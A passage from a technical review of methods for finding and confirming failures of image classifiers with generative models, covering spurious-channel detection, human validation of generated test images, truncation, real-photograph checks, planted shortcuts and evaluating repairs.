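7. *Relabel.* The vision-language model labels the boundary images as "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". Images from spurious channels keep their original label.

If a face with glasses has y = 4 and a channel has α = 0.2, step 3 lowers the channel by 10, which should lower the logit by about 2. That exceeds the threshold of 1.6, so the channel is influential. If a face without glasses has y = −4, step 3 raises the same channel by 10.

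Chen and colleagues compared three ways of estimating α on 50 seeds. The first uses the gradient, the second (SmoothGrad) averages it over ten noisy copies of the code, and the third changes each channel slightly and reruns the model, 9,088 times in all.

| Screening method | Average fall in logit | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.506 | 5.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.581 | 5.8 |
| One run per channel | 0.062 | 139.5 |

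They chose SmoothGrad. Only the third method works without access to the model's internals, so someone testing a closed model would wait 24 times as long and find channels with much weaker effects.

The fixed step of 10 compares channels fairly only if they have similar scales. If one channel has a standard deviation of 5 and another has one of 20, the step moves the first by two standard deviations and the second by half of one. This difference alone will make the first look more influential. Chen and colleagues say that channel values lie in stable ranges. Setting the step in standard deviations would avoid the problem of differing scales.

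### Checking the vision-language model against people

Because the labels depend on a vision-language model, Chen and colleagues compared the answers of seven such models with human answers. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 69 participants answered 1,069 questions, and the researchers discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks. Both people and models labelled images near the boundary and judged whether an edit had changed the glasses.

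Judging edits was harder. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and OpenAI's o4-mini agreed best with people, and Chen and colleagues used the Qwen model from then on because it was also cheap and fast. On boundary images, every model except a small one from Mistral agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

The study tested only answers about glasses. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore changes in lighting or colour tone, so the model's answer does not show that the edit changed only one attribute. If a channel clearly changes the glasses and slightly changes something else, Detect counts it as relevant and ignores the other change. A channel that adds glasses and slightly darkens the eyebrows would therefore count as relevant even if the eyebrows caused most of the change in the logit.

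### Detect against Mimicry

For test generation, Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry, the boundary search that mixes the codes of two classes. Both tools started from 50 seeds per task. For car detection and dog breeds, they used Detect*, a reduced version that skips the relevance step. The car generator draws only cars, so they treated all its channels as irrelevant. For dogs, they did not trust a general vision-language model to tell similar breeds apart.

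| Task | Tool | Seconds | Image change | Structural similarity | Distance from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Detect | 1.3 | 0.084 | 0.730 | 0.035 |
| | Detect* | 1.3 | 0.088 | 0.731 | 0.060 |
| | Mimicry | 96.8 | 0.250 | 0.420 | 2.996 |
| Gender | Detect | 1.3 | 0.098 | 0.668 | 2.442 |
| | Detect* | 3.8 | 0.115 | 0.714 | 0.566 |
| | Mimicry | 96.3 | 0.247 | 0.415 | 1.867 |
| Cars | Detect* | 3.2 | 0.094 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
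| | Mimicry | 51.0 | 0.251 | 0.332 | 0.259 |
| Dogs | Detect* | 3.7 | 0.073 | 0.819 | 0.457 |
| | Mimicry | 12.3 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.422 |

High values are better for structural similarity and low values for everything else.

Detect changed the images less than Mimicry did in every task. This follows almost directly from the design, because Detect moves one channel while Mimicry blends two different pictures. Distance from the boundary is the more informative comparison, but its results are mixed. Mimicry came significantly closer for cars and slightly, but not significantly, closer for dogs. For gender, it came closer than the full version of Detect, but Detect* came closest. Chen and colleagues explain that gender involves many visible features at once, so using only relevant channels can hinder the search, and that the car detector may react only to coarse changes.

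The times in this table may also leave out part of the work, because screening with SmoothGrad took 5.8 seconds in the earlier experiment, longer than the whole run for any task here. With 5.8 seconds added, Detect would still be about 14 times as fast as Mimicry for glasses, but only slightly faster for dogs.

### Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy

Chen and colleagues then used Detect to compare two classifiers that recognise glasses. ResNet50, a convolutional network they had fine-tuned end to end, correctly classified 99.70 per cent of the CelebA test faces. SWAG, a vision transformer with a small trainable part on top of a fixed main network, correctly classified 99.17 per cent. They had chosen SWAG because earlier work reported that it resists spurious features.

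They started from 88 seeds for each classifier and kept the channels that influenced more than one image. Their measure is the *relevance ratio*, the share of influential channels that are task-relevant.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a relevant change | 329 | 55 |
| Images with a spurious change | 86 | 113 |
| Relevant channels | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious channels | 36 | 56 |
| All channels kept | 94 | 60 |
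| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The strongest spurious channels for ResNet50 changed details such as clothing, the style of the glasses frames and the height of the eyebrows. For SWAG, they changed the width and outline of the face, the lighting and the exposure. Frame style may not be a spurious attribute, because a thin, pale frame is harder to see than a thick black one. Some loss of confidence is therefore reasonable, even though the correct answer is still "glasses".

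Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG's fixed main network could not adapt to the task. But the two classifiers also differ in architecture and original training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. Training the same transformer twice, with its main network fixed in only one of the runs, would test whether fixing it matters.

They also tried SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a prediction. The heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the area around the eyes, where glasses and eyebrows are close together. Editing only the glasses or only the eyebrows can separate their effects, which a heatmap cannot do.

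### Channels with two labels

For both models, the relevant and spurious channels sum to more than the total number of channels. ResNet50 has 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels, which sum to 104, but it has only 94 channels. SWAG has 39 and 56, which sum to 95, but it has only 60. If every channel has at least one label, then 10 of ResNet50's channels and 35 of SWAG's have both. A majority vote would give each channel a single label, so the published counts seem to come from before the vote.

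The published ratios are 68/104 and 39/95, which count these channels twice. Other ways of counting give quite different results:

| A channel or image counts as relevant if | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| it has the label "relevant", with double labels counted twice (published) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| the channel changes the glasses in at least one image | 68/94 = 0.72 | 39/60 = 0.65 |
| the channel changes the glasses in every image it influences | 58/94 = 0.62 | 4/60 = 0.07 |
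| the individual image shows a change in the glasses | 329/415 = 0.79 | 55/168 = 0.33 |

The second row follows the formal definition of a relevant feature. ResNet50 leads in every row, so the ranking is fairly safe, but its lead ranges from 0.07 to 0.55. Anyone who compares models by this ratio therefore has to state how they counted. The exact overlap is also uncertain because of another mismatch in the ResNet50 counts. 142 channels dropped out because each influenced only one image, which should account for 142 images, but only 133 dropped out.

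Some double labels could be mistakes by the vision-language model, since one wrong answer is enough to give a channel a second label. ResNet50's 94 channels influenced an average of 4.4 images each, so an error rate of about 2.5 per cent would give 10 of them a second label. SWAG's 60 channels influenced an average of 2.8 images each, so the same error rate would give only about 4 of them a second label, but 35 have one. Either SWAG's images were much harder to judge, or many of these channels change the glasses in some faces and something else in others.

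The second possibility is a serious problem for any method that gives a channel one name. A channel might thicken the frames on a face with glasses and darken the skin around the eyes on a face without them. A majority vote would hide the less common effect. It is safer to keep the label with each pair of images and to report a channel as spurious only for the images in which the glasses stayed the same.

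### Repairing the glasses classifier

To repair ResNet50, Chen and colleagues retrained its last layer on a mixture of 80 per cent original photographs and 20 per cent generated images with the new labels. They held out a fifth of the generated images for testing. Accuracy on the held-out images rose from 0.935 to 1.000, while accuracy on the ordinary CelebA test set stayed at 0.997.

The unchanged CelebA result is useful because retraining on generated images can easily make a model worse on real ones. The perfect score is weaker evidence because, as in VATLD's repair, the training and test images come from the same generator and can include edits of the same original. Here the vision-language model also labeled both sets, so the classifier may have learned to reproduce that model's labels for this generator's faces.

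The score also does not show that the classifier stopped relying on eyebrows or clothing. One could test this by running Detect on the repaired classifier with new seeds and comparing the number of images with a spurious change to the earlier count of 86, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a test.

### When the response shows a cause

The tester made the edit, and the model gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so the edit certainly caused the change in output. The doubtful part is its name. Suppose a factor z is named for attribute a but also changes attribute b a little. The response of the output y is then

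dy/dz = (∂y/∂a)(da/dz) + (∂y/∂b)(db/dz).

Marx and colleagues derive a similar sum, in which the leakage term disappears if the code is perfectly disentangled. For example, one step of a "darkness" factor might lower the brightness by 1 unit and shift the lamp's hue by 0.1 units. If the detector loses 0.02 in confidence per unit of lost brightness and 1.5 per unit of hue shift, its confidence falls by 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. Nearly nine tenths of this drop comes from the small change in hue. A disentanglement score cannot rule this out, because it is computed without the model under test.

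The tester may say that darkness caused the fall if three conditions hold:

- both images come from the generator and differ in one factor;
- a person has looked for other changes, and the tester has measured those that they found;
- making those other changes alone, by the same amounts, produces only a small part of the response.

If the tester has no separate control for hue, they can restore the lamp's original pixels in the darkened scene and rerun the detector. If the detector's confidence recovers, the scene's darkness was not the main cause. If the factor changes another attribute and the tester can neither undo that change nor test it separately, they can conclude only that the factor as a whole lowers the detector's confidence.

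When an edit to one attribute also changes another, the two are often correlated in the training images. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows faces that an earlier method, ACE, edited from young to old. ACE gave some of the women dark patches on the chin, because age and beards are correlated among the men in the data. An age classifier could be responding to the beard in such a picture. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) measured a concept's effect by using a VAE to generate pairs of images from the same latent code, changing only the value of the concept. They warn that the VAE probably reduces such confounding without removing it, and that "complete confidence is hard to come by".

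The guidance that makes edits stronger can also make leakage worse. A diffusion model usually predicts the noise in an image twice, once with the requested attributes c and once without any (∅), and then exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε(∅) + ω(ε(c) − ε(∅)).

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that the single weight ω strengthens every attribute in c, including those that should stay as they are, which it calls *attribute amplification*. If c describes a dark scene with faint glare, and darkness contributes 0.2 to the difference and glare 0.1, then ω = 3 turns these into 0.6 and 0.3. The paper's method divides the attributes into groups with separate weights, such as 3 for darkness and 1 for glare, which gives 0.6 and 0.1. This reduced unwanted changes in the paper's experiments on photographs and medical images. The method assumes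 that the groups are independent given the noisy image, and that the user knows which attributes the edit should affect.

Changing one attribute should sometimes change another. Street lamps come on at dusk, so an image of a dark street with its lamps off doesn't represent dusk well. A tester can measure the effect of darkness alone by holding the lamps fixed, or the effect of dusk on the detector by letting them change too. For the second kind of test, *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) uses a causal graph of which attributes affect which others. Its method, ImageCFGen, encodes the image, changes one attribute, updates those that depend on it according to the graph, and generates a new image. Because the updates follow the graph, an error in the graph will make the test result wrong too.

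Even a clean edit shows only what the model responds to. If adding glasses makes an age classifier predict "old", this does not show whether older people wear glasses more often. Lang and colleagues stress that the changed output may reflect biases in the classifier's training. This distinction is especially important in medicine. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applied StylEx to eye photographs and chest X-rays, then had a panel of technical, medical and social experts discuss each attribute. A later review, *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, notes that the method was not designed to infer causality and may suggest hypotheses for further study.

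Changing one attribute at a time can also miss failures that require two changes. In the Shapley example, darkness and foliage each lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, so a tester who starts from bright lights in front of sky would find neither alarming. Together they lower it to 0.3. If the images are already dark, changing the background from sky to foliage lowers the confidence by 0.5. The starting images should therefore include the rare combinations from the dataset summary. StylEx can also search for combinations directly. It keeps the channel with the largest effect on an image, then looks for the next one to add, and repeats this until the predicted class changes.

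## Deciding whether a generated failure is real

A model's wrong answer on a generated image can have four causes, and each needs its own check.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The image is unrealistic or unrecognisable | Ask people what it shows, with "none of these" as an option |
| The correct label has changed | Compare the label people choose with the one the search assumed |
| The model reacts to traces of the generator | Run it on an unchanged copy from the same generator |
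| The model has a defect | Look for the same failure in real photographs with the same attributes |

The tester should check the reported failures directly, because a random sample of generated images understates how often the generator is to blame for them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 generated images show the wrong object, and the model fails on 1 per cent of the other 9,900. About 99 per cent of a random sample would show the right object. But if the model correctly names the objects in the 100 faulty images, the search counts those answers as failures too. It then reports 199 failures, 100 of which the generator caused.

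### Asking people what the image shows

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. A digitally altered image of a dog may look fake and still be valid by this definition.

The study compared five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD changes a latent code, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generator's early layers. DeepJanus redraws a digit by moving the control points of its outline. Each tool made 100 misclassified images from handwritten 5s and 100 from house-number 5s. Every tool except DeepJanus also made 20 from the ImageNet class "pizza".

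Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each image, and 220 workers took part in all. They chose a class or said that the image showed no digit, house number or real object. Riccio and Tonella accepted only workers who passed an attention check, and left out images when the two workers disagreed about whether they were valid. In the table, the first number is the percentage of images that were valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their original label.

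| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

SINVAD's house-number images show why both questions are necessary. The workers agreed about the validity of 74 of the 100 images and accepted 67 as valid. Most of those 67 looked like house numbers with a different digit. At most about six still showed the original 5, so a tester who reported all 100 images as failures could defend only those six or so.

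Riccio and Tonella think SINVAD did badly here because it lets values in the generator go outside the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations prevents this. DLFuzz did well on digits and ImageNet because it changes pixels only slightly, but this also means its images add little to the photographs it starts from.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adds an "Unsure" answer and a separate realism rating from 0 to 1. It argues that a cartoon-like image is a doubtful test input even if people recognise the object. This stricter view makes sense for a detector that only receives pictures from a car's camera.

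It also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between assessors after correcting for chance. If two people each call 90 per cent of images valid, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

For traffic lights, I would show assessors each picture without the expected answer and let them choose red, yellow, green, off, "no traffic light" or "unsure". I would also mix in some real photographs to measure how often people reject or mislabel those.

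### Newer generators

Better generators have reduced the problem on some kinds of image. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same genetic search on a VAE, a GAN and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. Each search began with up to 100 images the classifier got right. Pairs of assessors, 364 people in all, then judged the failures. The table gives the number of failures, how many were judged valid, and how many of those also kept their label, for the larger of two starting step sizes.

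| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Of the 1,104 failures, 363 (33 per cent) passed both checks. With the smaller starting step, 271 of 715 (38 per cent) did. The starting step size may matter so little because the search doubles the step whenever it stops making progress. Images on which the assessors disagreed count as unconfirmed here, whereas Riccio and Tonella left them out, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

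The diffusion model was the best choice for photographs of objects and the worst for handwritten digits. It was also slow, taking 1.9 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, against 0.002 for the GAN. At 25 images per round, generated one at a time, finding a failure takes about 11 minutes with diffusion and one second with the GAN. But the assessors had to look at 14 GAN failures to confirm one, compared with only 2.4 diffusion failures, so diffusion is the better choice if people's time is the scarce resource.

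### Automatic validity checks

An automated validator can filter images before people see them. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, which both use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validators reject images it reconstructs too poorly. SelfOracle sets its error limit from the errors on training images, while DAIV also needs images from outside the domain.

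The validators agreed with people on 78 per cent of images, but both accepted all 26 of the SINVAD and Feature Perturbations images that people judged invalid. These two tools build images from patterns that a generative model has learned, and a VAE trained on the same data can reconstruct such patterns even when they don't form anything recognizable. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image from every tool.

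The validators also rejected images that people had no trouble with, often because of a little noise on the normally black background of a digit. Neither validator checks the label, so a 5 that has become a clean 6 passes. A filter like this may save some work when a tool changes pixels, but it can't replace the assessors for images from a latent space.

### Truncation

A simple way to get more realistic images from a StyleGAN is *truncation*, which pulls each code w towards the average code w̄:

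w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with 0 < ψ ≤ 1.

The code is unchanged when ψ = 1. Lowering ψ to 0.6 keeps 60 per cent of the code's distance from the average, so a value of 3 becomes 2.2 if the average is 1. Images generated from codes near the average usually look more realistic and more alike.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how truncation affects test images. Their main method truncates a code, then mixes in the code of a rival class until the classifier's prediction changes. An adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each seed until it produces a usable image. A simpler method only lowers ψ until the prediction changes.

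Two assessors judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class, without knowing which setting had produced it. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Diversity is the average visual difference between the accepted images, measured by LPIPS.

| Images | Setting | Seeds tried | Accepted, of 25 | Diversity | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No truncation | 504 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2% |
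| | ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4% |
| | Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 | 9.3% |
| | Truncation only | 499 | 19 | 0.156 | 3.8% |
| Clothes | No truncation | 431 | 23 | 0.240 | 5.3% |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.1% |
| | Adaptive | 169 | 22 | 0.214 | 13.0% |
| | Truncation only | 93 | 25 | 0.227 | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | No truncation | 275 | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7% |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7% |
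| | Adaptive | 255 | 13 | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| | Truncation only | 266 | 16 | 0.386 | 6.0% |

The fault rate is the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds, so it is not a separate measure of how many faults the classifier has. On digits, it doubled at ψ = 0.6 mainly because people accepted more of the images. That increase, from 11 to 20 of 25, is probably real (p = 0.02 in Fisher's exact test), although ψ = 0.6 was the best of several settings. The increase on CIFAR-10, from 13 to 17, could easily be due to chance.

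Merabishvili and colleagues conclude that mixing codes finds more faults than truncation alone, but their results for clothes contradict this. For those images, truncation alone gave 25 accepted images from 93 seeds, far more than any mixing setting. I take from the study that moderate truncation is worth trying and that the best setting depends on the images.

Truncation removes many of the images with rare attributes that a tester may be looking for, and the diversity score only partly reflects this. Suppose darkness follows a normal distribution over the codes. Without truncation, 2.3 per cent of scenes are at least two standard deviations darker than average. At ψ = 0.6, only 0.04 per cent are that dark. The images become more believable partly because truncation removes difficult ones. Truncating only the layers that do not control darkness may keep some of the dark scenes.

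### Finding the same failure in real photographs

The best evidence that a failure is real comes from images the generator did not make. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) searched for failures with a text-to-image model instead of a list of factors, then looked for such evidence.

1. Imagen, a text-to-image model, draws many versions of "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and the classifier labels them.
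2. Flamingo, a captioning model, describes the images that the classifier got wrong.
3. Imagen draws new images from a caption, and the program compares their failure rate with that of the plain prompt.
4. The program shortens the caption, keeping the part that causes the failures.

A ResNet-50 classifier mistook flies for bees in images generated from descriptions that included "it is on a flower". It also mistook crayfish in a net for chain-link fences. Wiles and colleagues then used the same descriptions to create images with other generators and to find photographs through Google Image Search.

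| Source of images | Fly called bee | Same, on a flower | Crayfish called fence | Same, in a net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| DALL·E 2 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Google Image Search | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The Imagen figures use a stricter definition of failure, so only the direction of the change is comparable. The results from DALL·E 2 make it unlikely that the confusion of flies with bees comes from a quirk of Imagen. The photographs also suggest this, but there are too few of them to be conclusive. An increase from 0 to 4 in groups of 30 has a p-value of 0.11, and an increase from 0 to 2 is very weak evidence.

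A larger check covered 36 other confusions, using 100 photographs per description and five ResNet-50s. Six of the confusions were more common in photographs that fitted the description. For example, the networks mistook 10.3 per cent of flying robins for hummingbirds, compared with 1.1 per cent of robins in general. The other 30 confusions did not occur in any photograph.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal these failures. That could explain missing a mistake that affects 1 per cent of images, but the classifier misclassified 75 per cent of generated envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, and 42 per cent of generated white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs. Mistakes that common should have turned up among 100 photographs. Either the search results did not match the description, or the failure depended on how Imagen draws these objects. Someone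 has to look at the photographs to find out which.

Imagen drew the wrong object for 1.45 per cent of unambiguous prompts. This is twice the rate at which the classifier confused flies on flowers with bees, so a rare failure may be Imagen's error, and it is essential to inspect the failing images. Testing other classifiers on the same images doesn't help much. A second ResNet also failed on 78 per cent of the failures that Wiles and colleagues collected with the first, but any good classifier would appear to fail on a picture of a bee labelled "fly".

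Failure rates on generated images also do not predict failure rates in use. The ResNet-50 failed on 0.48 per cent of Imagen's fly images but 8 per cent of the fly images in the ImageNet test set, probably because Imagen draws typical flies. Imagen also gets the frequency of some traits wrong. About 9 per cent of its crayfish images contained a blue crayfish, while in nature roughly one crayfish in 10,000 is blue.

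### Taking or rendering the missing pictures

A tester with a large photograph collection can search it for suitable images before turning to a search engine. The tester can use the encoder to find candidates with the right factor values, but a person who does not know the model's output should confirm the attribute. The comparison group should match these images in everything else that matters, such as the mix of backgrounds in the invented foliage example.

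The number of photographs needed depends on the size of the effect. In that example, once the backgrounds were matched, the model failed on 12 per cent of dark images and 4 per cent of bright ones. Detecting such a difference with 80 per cent probability takes about 180 photographs of each kind. If the collection has only 20 dark ones, the tester has to take more, ideally of the same junctions at noon and at dusk.

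Rendering is an option when the combination is dangerous or rare. A graphics program can darken a scene without changing the lamp, and it also provides the correct bounding box. However, a detector may do badly on all rendered images, so the tester should first check that the detector finds the lights in ordinary rendered scenes. A failure that appears in the learned generator's images, in rendered scenes and in a few photographs is fairly convincing, since the three are unlikely to share a flaw.

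### Planting a shortcut

Besides checking individual failures, one can test the method that found them by giving it a model with a known fault. Speth and colleagues did this by mislabelling traffic signs with bright borders. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) offers a more systematic way to introduce shortcuts, though it was built to test classifiers rather than failure-finding methods.

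Each DiagViB-6 image contains one object on a grey background, and the user sets its position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture independently. The shape is a handwritten digit, and the texture comes from a greyscale photograph, which the program colours with two shades of one hue. To create a shortcut, the user restricts which values occur together in training, for example by making every 2 blue and every 4 red. Testing on red 2s and blue 4s then shows whether the classifier learned shape or hue.

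With no shortcut in the training images, a ResNet-18 recognised every attribute with at least 99 per cent accuracy, except texture (62 per cent). When each shape had its own hue in training, the network learned hue instead of shape, and its accuracy for shape on new combinations fell to about zero, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. When 5 per cent of the training images broke this rule, accuracy for shape rose back to 98 per cent.

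Not every planted shortcut works. The ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut for all the other attributes and never used texture for any of them. A method that fails to report a planted texture shortcut may therefore be right. Here is how I would use the benchmark to test a failure-finding method:

1. Train one shape classifier on images in which every shape has its own hue, and another on images with all combinations.
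2. Confirm that the first classifier fails on new combinations and the second does not.
3. Run the method on both, without telling its user which attribute is involved.
4. Count a success if hue ranks above the other four irrelevant attributes for the first classifier. Count a false alarm if the method reports a strong dependence on hue for the second.
5. Repeat with other pairs of attributes and with a few exceptions to the rule.

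Guessing would succeed one time in five, so a single success proves little.

The generator's training images determine how hard this test is. If they all follow the rule, there are no red 2s among them, and training does not require the generator to separate hue from shape. If they contain all combinations, the task is easier than most real ones. Including a few exceptions in both training sets is an awkward compromise, because with 5 per cent of exceptions the ResNet-18 had hardly any shortcut left to find. Reporting results for both kinds of generator is best.

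DiagViB-6 has no control for background, though Eulig and colleagues list one as a future extension. Its single-object images are also much simpler than street scenes. A method that misses hue in these images will probably miss it in photographs too, but a method that detects it may still fail on photographs.

### Judging a repair

Developers often retrain the model on the generated failures and report that it now handles them. A perfect score on more images from the same generator, like that of Detect's repaired glasses classifier, is weak evidence that the repair worked. The repaired model needs to be tested on real photographs that were not used to find the failure or choose the repair.

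The result should also cover the groups that the repair was not meant to help. Suppose a fresh test set has 1,000 dark and 9,000 bright photographs:

| | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 240 (24%) | 180 (18%) |
| Bright | 360 (4%) | 432 (4.8%) |
| All | 600 (6%) | 612 (6.1%) |

Reporting only the results on dark photographs makes the outcome look like a success, although the model now makes more mistakes overall. VATLD's last repair involved a similar trade-off between yellow and green lights. Anyone deciding whether such a trade-off is worthwhile needs to know both the gain and the loss.

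The net change in errors can also hide how much the model has changed. A drop of 60 errors might mean that 60 errors were fixed and no new ones appeared, or that 200 were fixed and 140 new ones appeared. Because both models are tested on the same photographs, the tester can count fixed and new errors directly. If 12 errors are fixed and 6 new ones appear, the net gain of 6 could easily be due to chance.

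The tester should also make two comparisons that are missing from VATLD's trial. The first compares the repaired model with a copy that gets the same extra training without generated images. The second compares the original search for failures with a new search on the repaired model, with people again checking the failures it finds. If the new search succeeds as often as the original, the retraining has only taught the model the old examples.

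### A checklist for reading a test report

1. *Confirmed failures.* How many images did the search try, how many did the model get wrong, and how many of those did people confirm as valid with the expected label? Treat a bare failure count as an upper limit.
2. *Assessors.* Did they choose a label without seeing the expected one? How often did they disagree, and does the report count those images or drop them?
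3. *Unchanged copies.* Does the model give the right answer on the generator's copy before any attribute changes?
4. *Limits on the search.* How far could the codes move, and did truncation remove the rare conditions that the test was about?
5. *The named cause.* Did the tester change that attribute alone, and look for side effects?
6. *Real photographs.* How often does the model fail with and without the attribute, and on how many separate scenes? If there are none, the failure is still a hypothesis.
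7. *Planted faults.* Has the method found a known shortcut in similar images, and how often does it raise a false alarm on a model without one?
8. *Repairs.* Are there results on fresh real images for every group, next to a model with the same extra training?
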